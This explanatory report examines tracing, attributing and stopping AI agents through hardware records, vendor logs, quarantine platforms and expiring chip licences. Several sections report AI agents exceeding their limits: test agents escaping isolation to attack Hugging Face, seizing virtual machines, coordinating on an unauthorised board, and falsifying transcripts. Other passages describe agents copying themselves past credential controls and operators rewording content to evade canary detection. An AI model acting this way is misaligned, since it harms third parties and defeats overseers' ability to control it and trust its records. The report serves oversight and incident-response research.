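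The copy can still run without the credential. It can't sign orders, and some services may refuse unregistered agents, but it can use any website that doesn't require a credential. The original keeps renewing its lease from server 14, and its record stays accurate but doesn't mention the copy. Shorter leases, locks and lists of approved machines don't change this, because they all control the credential, which the copy isn't using.

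If the original shuts down after making the copy, its lease lapses within *L*, and someone may investigate. But leases also lapse when a server crashes or a network cable fails. If there were a million agents and one in a thousand missed a renewal on an ordinary day, investigators would have a thousand harmless cases to sort through. Even when they pick the right case, the link shows only where the agent was. That can still help, because the server's network logs may show where the agent sent a large amount of data, if the agent couldn't delete those logs.

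Tests in 2025 and 2026 found models increasingly able to copy themselves in controlled settings. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the best model of early 2023 succeeded on under 5% of 11 simplified tasks, while two models succeeded on over 60% by summer 2025, but it considers models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The institute had not yet seen evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

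A self-hosted agent has the most data to move. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines a full replica as one that includes the weights, the application code and the environment in which they run. The freely available models it lists range from 27 billion to a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the smallest needs 27 gigabytes of memory and fits on a single Nvidia H100, which has 80. The largest needs 1,000 gigabytes, so its weights alone would take up thirteen H100s. Few computers outside data centres have that much memory, and data centre owners usually charge for it and can notice when a customer isn't paying.

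In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly argues that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would also be very conspicuous. Each transfer would take about 13 minutes at a gigabit a second, but it would be noticed only if somebody was monitoring the network. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports on a 2026 experiment with much higher success rates than a year earlier, but the target computers had weak defences and the researchers told the agents which ones to try. Outside a test, an agent would have to find vulnerable machines with powerful enough chips by itself, and good defences would stop most attempts.

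A copy also has to keep running after it arrives. AISI found that models did better at obtaining money and computing power than at setting up a copy and keeping access to the machine. In the controlled tests by Liu and colleagues, most models started extra copies, but far fewer completed a move to a separate deployment. None of those models was newer than mid-2025, so current ones may do better.

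The purchasing agent faces different limits, because its model is in the vendor's data centre. Its harness may be only a few megabytes, so neither memory nor network traffic would limit copying. The copy does need an account with a vendor. If it uses the manufacturer's account, the vendor can see the extra calls and close the account, although the copy may then switch to another vendor's model. Outgoing calls to a model are also much harder to spot in network traffic than a transfer of 100 gigabytes of weights.

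The hardware limit is weakening for small models as well. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimate that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. They expect the copying to be slow, with the number of copies taking days to double, and the small models they tested still made mistakes when they had to combine all the steps. But a television box in someone's home has no cloud provider and therefore no placement record, and its owner may not know that it can run a model.

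## Tracing a harmful act to a machine and a responsible party

The victim of a harmful act can't tell at first whether the agent behind it ran on a registered server or somebody's TV box. Investigators therefore start with whatever the victim's systems recorded and trace the act back to a machine, then to a person.

### From the victim's log to the operator

Suppose that at 14:03 on a Friday, a visitor to the supplier's website cancels two hundred orders placed by other customers. The supplier notices on Monday. Its log contains the time, the visitor's network address and requests, and any account or credential the visitor used. Many machines can share one public address, and the company that manages the address can then tell them apart only by the exact time and the port, a number that distinguishes one connection from another. If the supplier logged only the address, the investigator might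 be left with several hundred of that company's customers as possible matches.

If the visitor signed its requests with an agent credential, the registrar that issued the credential can look up the operator and the machine. Without a credential, the investigator has to follow the network address. Public registers show that the address belongs to the browser company, which can answer a lawful request with the customer's name and the address of the customer's harness. The cloud provider that holds the harness's address can then look up the server and the customer account. The account's payment details and sign-in history should lead to the operator.

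| Step | Evidence | Who holds it | What can break the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed traffic | Time, network address, port and content of each request | The victim | The log lacks detail, the clock is wrong, or an intruder deleted entries |
| Network address or agent credential | Registration of the address; issuer of the credential | Address registers; the registrar | A relay hides the source; the agent shows no credential or a stolen one |
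| Cloud provider | Which customer used the address at that moment | The provider or a reseller | The provider deleted the log or is in a country that ignores the request |
| Physical server | Placement record, perhaps with an attestation | The provider; a verifier | The agent moved and nobody updated the record |
| Customer account | Name, payment details, sign-in history | The provider or a reseller | The name is false, or a thief was using the account |
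| Operator | The agent's instructions and the harness's logs | The customer | The customer altered the logs or is another victim |

An investigator can often identify an agent's operator without finding the physical server, because the cloud provider can match the network address to a customer account. If the account details are accurate, they include the operator's name. The server's memory and disks may still contain evidence that the provider will soon overwrite, and its attestation can expose a false entry in the other records. A hardware link therefore helps little in tracing an honest operator whose agent has malfunctioned, but it helps more when the account details are false or several agents share the account.

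### The Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet but had been reaching it since 8 July, and they attacked Hugging Face while trying to solve their test tasks. It took until 20 July to connect the attack with OpenAI, although it should have been easy to trace because one company had built the models, set the tasks and controlled the machines where the agents started.

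Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the attacker as an autonomous agent system that worked through many short-lived sandboxes and passed commands through public web services. Commercial AI models refused to process the real attack commands in the company's log of more than 17,000 events, so Hugging Face analysed the log on its own machines with GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model. It reports that this took hours instead of days. The analysis showed what the agents had done, but Hugging Face could not determine whose they were, which model they used, or whether a vendor hosted that model.

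OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Staff linked the activity to a test run but saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the breach. Its investigators had also found the same account and the hostname of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI discovered its role. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

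The two companies made the match through a courtesy call about passwords, nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face announced it. The hostname could have led to OpenAI sooner, but a hostname in an attack log is ambiguous because its owner may be the attacker or someone whose server the attacker has taken over. If OpenAI had registered the server as an exit point for its test agents, with a contact who could answer at any hour, Hugging Face could have asked about the traffic as soon as it saw the hostname. That might have saved several days. However, OpenAI had not meant the agents to use that server as an exit, so it might not have registered it as one.

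The agents used access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users, including 14 that one agent found in a public dataset. If Hugging Face had tied each token to its owner's machine, copies would not have worked on other machines, though the agents also got in by exploiting flaws in Hugging Face's software. Binding the agents' own credentials would have helped Hugging Face less, because the agents had no reason to show them.

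A hardware link could have been more useful inside OpenAI, for working out which agent did what. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The board was on an internal server that supplied software packages. Until early July, many test runs shared a login for that server, so the login did not show which agent had used it. A separate credential for each agent, tied to its sandbox, would have made it easier to tell them apart.

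Investigators also need to know that the logs are true. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. In the technique that worked, an agent ran a different command from the one its transcript showed. A machine could keep its own record of commands, out of the agent's reach, and have its root of trust sign it. The recording software would have to be well protected, because an agent that controlled it could get the hardware to sign a false log. OpenAI reports that on 9 July two agents gained full control of the virtual machines containing their sandboxes.

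METR's account depends largely on evidence from the operator. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI, which supplied the transcripts and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR also says its own data missed a small part of the activity.

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. OpenAI staff traced it to the right test and found agents using the package server to pass messages. The on-call staff misjudged how dangerous the agents were and advised that there was no need to stop the run. A better trace would not have corrected that decision, because the staff already knew where the agents were.

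### A report after 84 days

In another case, an AI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The Australian government received a report of the access on 10 September, 84 days later.

An investigator who started on 10 September would find nothing in a log that a company deletes after 30 or 60 days. A log kept for 90 days would still contain the access, but only for six more days. That is too short if the investigator has to learn from each company which one to ask next. With four companies in the chain and two weeks for each answer, the request would reach the fourth company on day

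84 + 3 × 14 = 126

after the access. Six months of storage would be enough, and three would not. The investigator could ask each company to preserve its logs immediately, but can't send that request to a company whose involvement is still unknown.

A hardware link could have shortened the investigation, but it would not have made the report come sooner, because a stored record has no effect until somebody searches it. If the portal had required a credential bound to a machine, its log would have held the agent's identifier from 18 June, and investigators could have gone directly to the registrar. But an agent that entered through public pages would have left only ordinary traffic records. If the operator knew of the access early, a duty to report it within days would have saved more time than any improvement in tracing.

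### Searching the model vendor's logs

*Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a method that needs no hardware record: going directly to the model vendor, whose logs connect every call to an account. The paper accepts that existing methods can solve individual cases, but argues that agents will cause incidents faster than investigators can follow each one from company to company.

1. An authorised party, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, plants distinctive content where the agent will read it. The paper calls the signal in this content a canary.
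2. The authorised party notes when the agent reads the content.
3. It sends the canary and a narrow time window to every participating vendor.
4. Each vendor searches the sessions active in that window and identifies the accounts behind any matches.

The vendor can then warn the customer, suspend the account or release the account details under legal process. The authorised party never sees unrelated sessions, and honest operators don't have to register anything.

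The simplest canary is a unique string, such as an invented reference code on a web page. It might work even for an agent that never returns. The paper allows any sufficiently long text that the agent has read to serve as a canary, if it is unique within the time window. For example, a supplier that prints and logs a different reference number on every cancellation page could have the vendors search for the numbers it showed at 14:03 on Friday.

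A dishonest operator can remove such strings by having software reword everything before it reaches the model. The paper therefore adds canaries that consist of meaning or style, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a web page. Each of these is common, but a particular combination is rarer. The authorised party secretly draws *k* properties from a list of *n* and works them into the content. The vendor runs a classifier over the sessions and reports a match when it detects at least *m* of the *k*. With a list of 30 and a draw of five, there are 142,506 possible combinations. An operator who knows the list but not the draw can be certain of escaping only by suppressing

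*n* − *m* + 1

properties, or 28 of the 30 when *m* is three. Removing that much would also deprive the agent of information it needs for its task.

The researchers tested the method on conversations, web agents and a hacking agent. For the conversations, they generated 200,000 synthetic twelve-turn dialogues. For the web agents, they used real pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The hacking agent, which used a model with nine billion parameters, attempted fifteen purpose-built exercises. In the conversations and hacking exercises, unique strings worked perfectly whenever they reached the model intact. Results for combinations of five properties were mixed.

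| Setting | Properties required for a match | Marked sessions found, no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after rewriting aimed at the listed properties | Unmarked sessions that also match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

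General rewording does little damage to the mark, but an operator who knows the list of properties can defeat the five-property version in most conversations. Planting nine properties helps: in a separate test, the vendor still found 84.7% of marked conversations after targeted rewriting. That rewriting doubled the length of the messages and lost more than a quarter of the names and numbers in them. Similar rewriting also made the agent worse at the hacking exercises, cutting its success rate from 39% to 17% with six properties planted and from 31% to 9% with seven.

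False matches are a bigger practical problem than the table suggests, because almost every session the vendor searches is innocent. If 10,000 unmarked conversations are active in the window, a false-match rate of 1.5% produces 150 innocent matches alongside at most one guilty one. With nine properties planted and six required, the rate falls to 0.20%, or 20 innocent matches, but the vendor then finds only 79% of marked conversations. The authorised party could plant a second canary with a new draw and keep only the sessions that match both times. If the errors were independent, the expected number of innocent matches would be

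10,000 × 0.002² = 0.04

and the chance of finding the right session 0.79², or about 62%. Real errors would overlap, since a session that naturally contains many of the listed properties is likely to match twice. The agent would also have to come back and read the second canary.

These rates may not hold for a real vendor. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The false-match rate for hacking also comes from only 150 sessions.

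In the Hugging Face case, this kind of search might have worked within a day. The agents had read internal Hugging Face data, some of it presumably unique, and OpenAI had the agents' transcripts. Hugging Face didn't know which vendor to ask, but this method involves sending the same request to all of them. OpenAI would have had to search its internal test runs as well as its customers' sessions.

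The method can't find an agent whose operator hosts the model, and the paper excludes such agents from its scope. The paper argues that capable attackers mostly use vendors' models, and cites a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against roughly thirty targets. But Hugging Face's own analysis of the July attack shows that a self-hosted model can also do demanding security work. If the July attackers had used one, every vendor's search would have found nothing, and Hugging Face couldn't have told whether the agent was self-hosted or had evaded the search.

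A hardware link could be most useful for these self-hosted agents. If the operator rents AI chips, the cloud provider has a customer account and perhaps a placement record, which together replace the missing vendor log. If the operator owns the chips, the investigator may have only a network address and the name of its internet provider. A bound credential would help in either case, but only if the operator had registered the agent and the agent used the credential.

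### When the machine belongs to another victim

A trace may lead to a machine whose owner had nothing to do with the agent. Cloud providers rent their machines to customers, and a customer may have lost control of a machine to an intruder. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a container that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and attacked Hugging Face from there. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s powerful AI agents ran amok and hacked multiple services* relays a Reuters finding that the customer's unsecured code had left the container exposed online. Modal told OpenAI that Modal's platform had not been compromised.

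An accurate placement record for that container would have led from Hugging Face to Modal and then to Modal's customer, but Modal and the customer were both innocent. Following the access tokens instead would have led to Hugging Face users whose tokens had leaked. The agents also connected the container to Hugging Face's private network, so some of their requests to its code repositories appeared to come from a machine inside that network.

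To trace an attack past a hijacked machine, the investigator has to find out who was controlling it. Connections that came in just before the attack, and any program the owner did not install, matter more at this stage than the outgoing attack traffic. The investigator then repeats the trace from the address behind those connections. In this case the evidence survived. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes the company's later account, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. A more careful agent would have deleted those logs. The cloud provider's records of network traffic might then have been the only way to continue, because an intruder who controls a customer's container can't normally alter them.

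Stronger machine evidence can make a false accusation more convincing. If malware on the manufacturer's server has the TPM sign a fraudulent order, the supplier receives a valid signature from a known machine, and the manufacturer has to prove that someone else was in control. The signature is much better evidence of which server was used than of who was responsible. It justifies preserving the server's logs and calling its owner, but a penalty should require more evidence, such as instructions in which the operator set the harmful task. *Who Owns This Agent?* similarly recommends that the standard for a match in its log searches depend on the consequences of an error.

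Blame can also spread to organisations whose names appear in the evidence. OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks that other people maintain. According to the summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the maintainers had no part in running the evaluation. OpenAI has since also separated other incidents from this one. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that companies should date such corrections so that readers can see what each company knew and why its account changed. Dated corrections would also suit a registry of agents, where a silent correction could leave an innocent operator with a bad reputation at every service that had copied the uncorrected entry.

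### From the machine to someone who can pay

Finding the operator does not settle who should compensate the victim. *How to Count AIs* opens with a story set in 2030. A householder taps "Yes" to let an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection, and the assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection to the contractor. A trace to the hardware would end at the router of the householder, who had only agreed to let the assistant improve the home connection.

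The article distinguishes two kinds of identification. "Thin" identity connects each action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identity picks out each agent as a distinct, lasting unit with stable goals, so that the law can impose duties and penalties on the agent itself. According to the article, thin identity is necessary but insufficient, because people will not be able to supervise agents that run for long periods and make decisions nobody reviews. If a penalty would set back its goals, a competent agent should avoid the conduct that leads to it, whether or not the agent is conscious.

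Hardware can't supply thick identity, since one conversation with a model may move between chips in several countries. The article instead proposes the A-corp, the registered entity that signs its actions with a key. Like a company, an A-corp could own property, make contracts and be sued, but AI agents would run it. Its human owners would have to be identifiable and would be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. The A-corp would pay other damages from its own assets, including the computing power its agents need.

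Those assets are also supposed to solve the problem of telling agents apart. An agent managing an A-corp would have reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, because others might waste or steal the assets. A-corps that chose badly would lose money and eventually be unable to pay for computing power. According to the article, the surviving A-corps would behave like single actors with coherent goals, so a court could treat each one as a single defendant.

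According to the article, the legal scholar Jack Balkin takes the opposing view that the law needs only to divide rights and duties among human beings. The Hugging Face case gives this view some support. METR found that one agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active, and that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work derived from its instructions. It would be hard to decide whether the wrongdoer was this coordinator, the 700 agents that joined the attack or all 1,200 on the board. Nobody has to decide this for victims to be compensated, because OpenAI operated all the agents and can pay. Thick identity matters more when the operator has no money, can't be found or could not have prevented the harm.

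An A-corp is also least likely to help in those cases. An intruding agent can leave its acts unsigned, and under the proposal an act without an A-corp's digital certificate is not legally the A-corp's. The article argues that voluntary adoption will not be enough and discusses legal mandates, but a mandate binds mainly operators who intend to comply. The article also assumes that agents will need their own property. In July the agents used other people's accounts and another customer's container, so losing an A-corp's assets might not have hindered them. A machine record could connect an unsigned act to the A-corp that rented the server, which the certificate alone can't do, but not if the server was stolen.

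An A-corp may also have too little money to pay for the damage it causes. If it owns $5,000 and causes $500,000 of damage, the victim recovers 1% unless the owners were at fault. An operator could set up an A-corp with few assets to limit what victims can recover. Compulsory insurance or a minimum level of assets would reduce the problem, but the cost might keep small operators out.

The article addresses several objections, including anthropomorphism, "treacherous turns" and the gradual loss of human power. Anthropomorphism is the easiest to answer, because a company is already a legal person without being conscious. A treacherous turn is a more serious problem, because an agent may obey the law only while it is weak enough for penalties to deter it, and liability can't restrain it after that. Humans could also lose power even if every A-corp pays its damages, because agents that run profitable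 A-corps could come to control a growing share of the economy.

A cloud provider is hard to blame for harm done by a customer's agent if it had no warning, but easier to blame if it received a precise report and left the agent running. A trace that reaches the provider quickly is therefore useful even if the operator is never found, because the provider then knows which virtual machine is involved and has to decide whether to stop it.

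## Stopping an agent through its hardware

A cloud provider that knows which virtual machine a harmful agent is using can stop that machine or take a narrower or broader action. The operator, the model vendor and anyone else who controls something the agent needs can also act. Which action to take depends on how fast it works, how much else it stops and whether the agent can continue elsewhere.

### Six ways to stop an agent

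The speeds below are rough estimates of how long each action takes once someone gives the order. They leave out the time needed to find the agent and decide to stop it, which can be days.

| Action | Speed | Who can do it | What else stops | Can the agent resume elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke a credential | Seconds if services check with the issuer; otherwise when the token expires | The issuer, such as a model vendor or bank; sometimes the operator | Only what that credential gives access to | It may never stop, if it has other credentials |
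| End the process | About a second | The operator, or anyone with administrator rights on the harness host | Other tasks in the same process | Yes, if something restarts it or a copy exists |
| Quarantine the network connection | Milliseconds to seconds | The operator or the cloud provider | Other agents that share the connection | Not the quarantined agent, but a copy can |
| Stop the virtual machine | Seconds to minutes | The operator or the cloud provider | Everything on that virtual machine | Yes, from a backup |
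| Power off the server | Seconds | The server's owner, usually the cloud provider | Every customer's work on that server | Yes, and the provider's own software may restart it |
| Let a chip's licence lapse | Hours to months, depending on the licence | Whoever signs the licences | Possibly all work on that chip | Yes, on a chip that has a valid licence or needs none |

Suppose that at 14:03 the purchasing agent starts ordering four thousand filters every few minutes. The manufacturer could revoke a credential, but the agent has several. Blocking its payment card stops card payments but not orders on account. Closing its account with the model vendor stops the model's replies, so the harness has no new instructions to carry out. If the manufacturer retires the agent in Drake's registry, a supplier that doesn't check with the registrar could still accept a five-minute token until 14:08.

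Ending the process stops the agent's loop almost at once, but operators often use software that automatically restarts a program after a crash, and it may bring the harness back within seconds. The security company CrowdStrike sells a tool that terminates an agent where it runs, keeps it from launching again and cuts off its access to the corporate network, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. The manufacturer could use such a tool on its own machines, but a supplier receiving the orders could not.

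A network quarantine preserves evidence, because it leaves the process and its memory intact, and it is easy to undo after a false alarm. But the agent can still change or delete files on its own machine, so the provider may want to pause the virtual machine soon afterwards and save a copy of its memory.

The cloud provider can quarantine or stop the virtual machine without the manufacturer's help, which is useful if the manufacturer can't be reached. Stopping the virtual machine would also stop the e-mail agent if both agents run on it. Powering off the physical server would interrupt perhaps a dozen other customers, and it might not stop the purchasing agent for long, because many cloud services restart a failed server's virtual machines on another server. Powering off the server makes sense mainly when an agent has broken out of its virtual machine and controls the server.

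For the purchasing agent, the provider would do best to cut the virtual machine's network connection, call the manufacturer, and stop the machine if nobody can explain the orders. The suppliers have to cancel any orders the agent has already placed, because none of the six actions does that.

### Harm to other users

Powering off hardware harms other people most when that hardware runs the model. Suppose the model vendor has 50 identical server groups, as in the earlier example, and each processes 40 calls at once, all from different customers. One of those 2,000 calls belongs to the purchasing agent.

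If the vendor powers off the group that is handling the agent's call, 39 other customers' calls fail too. The harness then repeats its call, which goes to one of the remaining 49 groups. If everyone else does the same, each group now handles

2,000 ÷ 49 ≈ 41

calls instead of 40. The shutdown has interrupted 39 innocent sessions and delayed the agent by a few seconds.

The vendor could also miss the agent. An agent spends much of its time waiting for web pages to load, and the purchasing agent might have a call in progress for only ten seconds of every minute. At a random moment, the chance that any group is working for it would then be one in six. The rest of the time, powering off the group that handled its last call would interrupt only other customers. To cut the agent off by hardware alone, the vendor would have to shut down all 50 groups and interrupt every customer, whereas closing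 the manufacturer's account would affect only the manufacturer.

The server that runs the agent's harness is a better target because the agent's loop stays there between calls to the model. The provider can stop only the agent's virtual machine, which leaves the server's other customers unaffected.

### NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform

On 28 September 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA announced a platform that automates one of these narrower actions, the quarantine, and runs it on a processor separate from the agent's. In its launch post, NVIDIA (2026) refers to recent reports that agents broke out of test environments and that some of them also misreported what they had done. It compares the remedy to sandboxing in web browsers, which became safer when developers isolated each page instead of trusting its author.

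The Open Agent Safety Platform has two main parts. OpenShell confines the agent in software, and Sentry monitors it from the separate processor.

#### OpenShell

NVIDIA's product page *OpenShell* describes four components: a sandbox, a supervisor, a gateway and a policy prover. The agent runs inside the sandbox, which restricts the files and networks it can reach. The operating system's kernel enforces these limits, which also apply to any program the agent writes or starts.

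Every network request from the sandbox goes through the supervisor, which runs outside the agent's workload and denies anything the operator hasn't permitted. For some common types of traffic, the supervisor can allow reading but block writing through the same interface. The manufacturer could let its agent look up a delivery date in a supplier's system but not change the delivery address.

The supervisor also keeps the real passwords and keys. It inserts them into a request only after the request passes the supervisor's checks, so the agent never has them. A thief who copied the harness would not get the credentials, and the manufacturer could withdraw a credential without searching for every place the agent might have saved it.

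The gateway manages the policies of many sandboxes at once. The policy prover uses formal logic to check whether a policy allows anything beyond the operator's limits, including access from an outside service. If the policy does, the prover gives a specific action that would break the limit. This can catch a gap that a person reading dozens of rules would miss. But the proof covers only the permissions that the operator has described to the prover, and the policy may still permit a mistaken order, such as one for forty filters of the wrong size.

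A software boundary can also have flaws. *Nvidia built the AI factory* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that in 2025 the security firm Wiz disclosed a critical flaw in NVIDIA's own Container Toolkit that let programs escape from their containers. An agent that escapes and takes control of the operating system could switch off any safeguard that runs on the same machine. Sentry is meant to keep working in that case.

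#### Sentry

Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a data processing unit (a network component with its own processor). In NVIDIA's reference design, the agent runs on the company's Vera CPU, and BlueField-4 is on the only path from that server to the model (NVIDIA, 2026). If the harness's calls are blocked there, it gets no further instructions from the model, and even a fully compromised operating system cannot reach the model another way.

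One of Sentry's two sources of information is the network traffic, which passes through a gateway program called DOCA Tower. According to an AI-generated summary that NVIDIA publishes with its post, Tower decrypts requests and checks them against the operator's rules, and specialised AI models classify the agent's messages, either as they pass through or separately.

The other source is the server's memory. A program called DOCA Argus reads selected parts of it without relying on the server's operating system. As NVIDIA described in an earlier post, Argus works out which programs are running and compares their hashes with a list of expected hashes. It also looks for unusual behaviour, such as a command shell opening unexpectedly.

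Sentry can quarantine an agent only after detecting a request that breaks a rule, a program that isn't on the list, or a departure from normal behaviour. Normal behaviour is the hardest to define. NVIDIA reasons that containers started from the same image should behave alike. That is true of a web server, but a purchasing agent may write a new program every hour to compare prices. Sentry would constantly quarantine that agent if normal behaviour were defined strictly, but could miss an intrusion if it were defined loosely.

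Reading memory from outside also conflicts with confidential virtual machines, which are designed to prevent it. An operator may have to choose between hiding an agent's data from the cloud provider and letting Argus inspect it.

The hardware requirement limits where Sentry can help. NVIDIA builds BlueField-4 into every compute and storage system of its Vera Rubin platform. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* reports that Sentry is available only on NVIDIA's own servers for now, while OpenShell is open source and also runs on other companies' processors. If the manufacturer rents an ordinary virtual machine, its agent could probably use OpenShell but not Sentry. A malicious operator can avoid both by choosing another server.

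#### The claim of milliseconds

NVIDIA says in its press release that if an agent tries to leave its software boundary, Sentry "quarantines and stops it in milliseconds". The release cites no test of this, and neither do HotHardware or Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon*. HotHardware notes that there are few details about what the claim means. The figure presumably covers only the time between detection and quarantine.

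How much those milliseconds matter depends on how Sentry checks the traffic. If it checks a request before letting it through, a forbidden order never leaves the server. If it analyses the traffic separately, some data gets out first. At 10 gigabits a second, a delay of five milliseconds lets through

10,000,000,000 × 0.005 ÷ 8 = 6,250,000 bytes

or about six megabytes, which could be an entire harness.

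NVIDIA vice president Justin Boitano told reporters that the platform could have prevented the Hugging Face attack if it had been used for early model evaluations, according to Mint's *Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform could stop Hugging Face-style AI hacks* (2026). The claim is partly plausible, because a separate processor on the network path would have kept working after two of the agents took control of their virtual machines.

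But a rule that allowed connections to OpenAI's package server would have stopped the agents' messages there only if it also restricted what the agents could write. OpenAI's staff had seen those messages and let the test continue, so Sentry would have needed a stricter rule than the staff thought necessary at the time. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* describes the platform as a safety net that enforces predetermined limits, not a universal off switch.

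The quarantine also has to be on the right machine. NVIDIA's press release mentions Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents, which run the agent's loop on one server and the sandboxes it works in on another. Quarantining a sandbox would cut the agent off from the files and services it was using there, but the loop would still be running and might be able to open another sandbox.

### Licences that expire on the chip

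Sentry lets an agent run until something looks wrong. With an expiring licence, the chip instead stops working unless someone renews the licence. *Resourced Authority* builds an oversight system around such a licence, which specifies a model, a compute budget, a start and end time, and a policy.

An authority signs the licence, and the chip checks the signature without needing a network connection. The chip then deducts each use from the budget and halts when either the budget or the time runs out. The budget has to be in units that a chip can measure, such as tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) or running time. The budget, *β*, is

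*β* = *D* × min(*Γ*, *ρ*)

where *D* is 1 if the agent has permission to run and 0 if it doesn't. *Γ* is a safety ceiling that outside evaluators certify and the chip enforces, and *ρ* is an amount that grows with public support for the agent. However popular the agent is, its budget can't exceed *Γ*.

The people affected by the agent decide whether it may run by contributing units of a special currency for or against it. To measure each side's support, the system adds the square roots of the individual contributions and squares the total. Five supporters who give 4 units each therefore produce

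(5 × √4)² = 100

while one opponent who gives 36 units produces only (√36)² = 36. The supporters win although they gave 20 units in total, because the formula rewards the number of contributors more than their wealth. The agent still needs a minimum level of support and a sufficient lead over the opposition. The designers can require a larger lead to start an agent than to keep it running, so that small changes in opinion don't switch it on and off.

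An auditor or a court-like body has to decide whether the agent caused harm, because the chip can't. Others can challenge the finding and appeal to a slower, more trusted process. If a finding of harm stands, the deployer loses the bond it deposited in advance, and the money goes to the opponents the agent harmed. In return, a deployer that stays within its licence owes no more than the bond.

A chip that works offline can't receive a cancellation, so a licence is a slow way to stop an agent. Suppose a licence allows 70 million tokens over seven days, and the agent normally uses 10 million a day. After two days it begins to do harm. At its usual pace it can continue for another five days. If it triples its pace, it uses up the remaining 50 million tokens in

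50 ÷ 30 ≈ 1.7 days

or 40 hours. The budget restrains an agent that speeds up, but not one that does harm at its normal pace. Shorter licences would help, at the cost of more frequent renewals and a greater risk that a failure at the signing authority halts honest agents.

The slowness is partly deliberate. *Resourced Authority* recommends a pause followed by a review, with due process for the deployer, rather than an instant kill switch. Deployers would be more willing to accept a pause, and an instant switch would be easier to abuse. The paper limits its proposal to agents with an identifiable community of affected people, reversible effects and activity that grows with compute. It excludes catastrophic harm, for which the safety ceiling must take precedence over any vote.

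This scheme doesn't suit the purchasing agent well. Ordering four thousand filters takes no more compute than ordering forty, so a token budget wouldn't prevent the mistake. The agent's model also runs on chips that serve many other customers, and a licence that halts the whole chip would stop their work too. To avoid that, a vendor would need a separate meter for each agent. The paper offers a formal model and leaves this kind of engineering to others, who are still prototyping the chip controls it relies on.

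### Switching to another model

Chip licences and account closures cut an agent off from its model, which is often the easiest part to replace. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, compares the model to an actor, who can be replaced by an understudy, and the harness to the stage and script. He told USA Today that if he lost his connection to OpenAI, he could switch to Anthropic, then to a model on another company's cloud, and finally to a Chinese one.

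This is a serious problem for any switch that a single vendor controls. If the purchasing agent has accounts with four vendors, and three close them within ten minutes but the fourth takes nine hours, the agent can keep running for nine hours.

A switch on the harness's side avoids the problem. On a server with Sentry, calls to every vendor go through the same BlueField-4 processor, so one quarantine can block them all. A cloud provider can do the same on older equipment by cutting the virtual machine's network connection. An agent that keeps a spare model on its own machine could still run its loop inside the quarantine, but it couldn't place any orders.

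Nguyen agrees that shutting down the harness stops the agent, but doubts that anyone can reliably do it. He says a harness is 20 to 30 lines of code that can run anywhere on the internet, often across several computers. He argues that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that a kill switch worked.

That conclusion is reasonable for an agent that has already made unauthorised copies of itself on unknown machines, but it is too pessimistic for the purchasing agent, whose only harness runs on a virtual machine that the provider can identify. An agent also cannot switch models unless its operator has set up a second account or the agent can open or steal one.

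### Deciding when to stop an agent

Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, told Cybernews that a kill switch is like a brake, because someone still has to know when to use it. In his view, the hard part is identifying the right agent in time and proving afterwards what it did. A machine record helps identify the agent, and a quarantine that preserves the agent's memory helps prove what it did. Neither helps determine whether an order for four thousand filters is a mistake or a large but genuine purchase.

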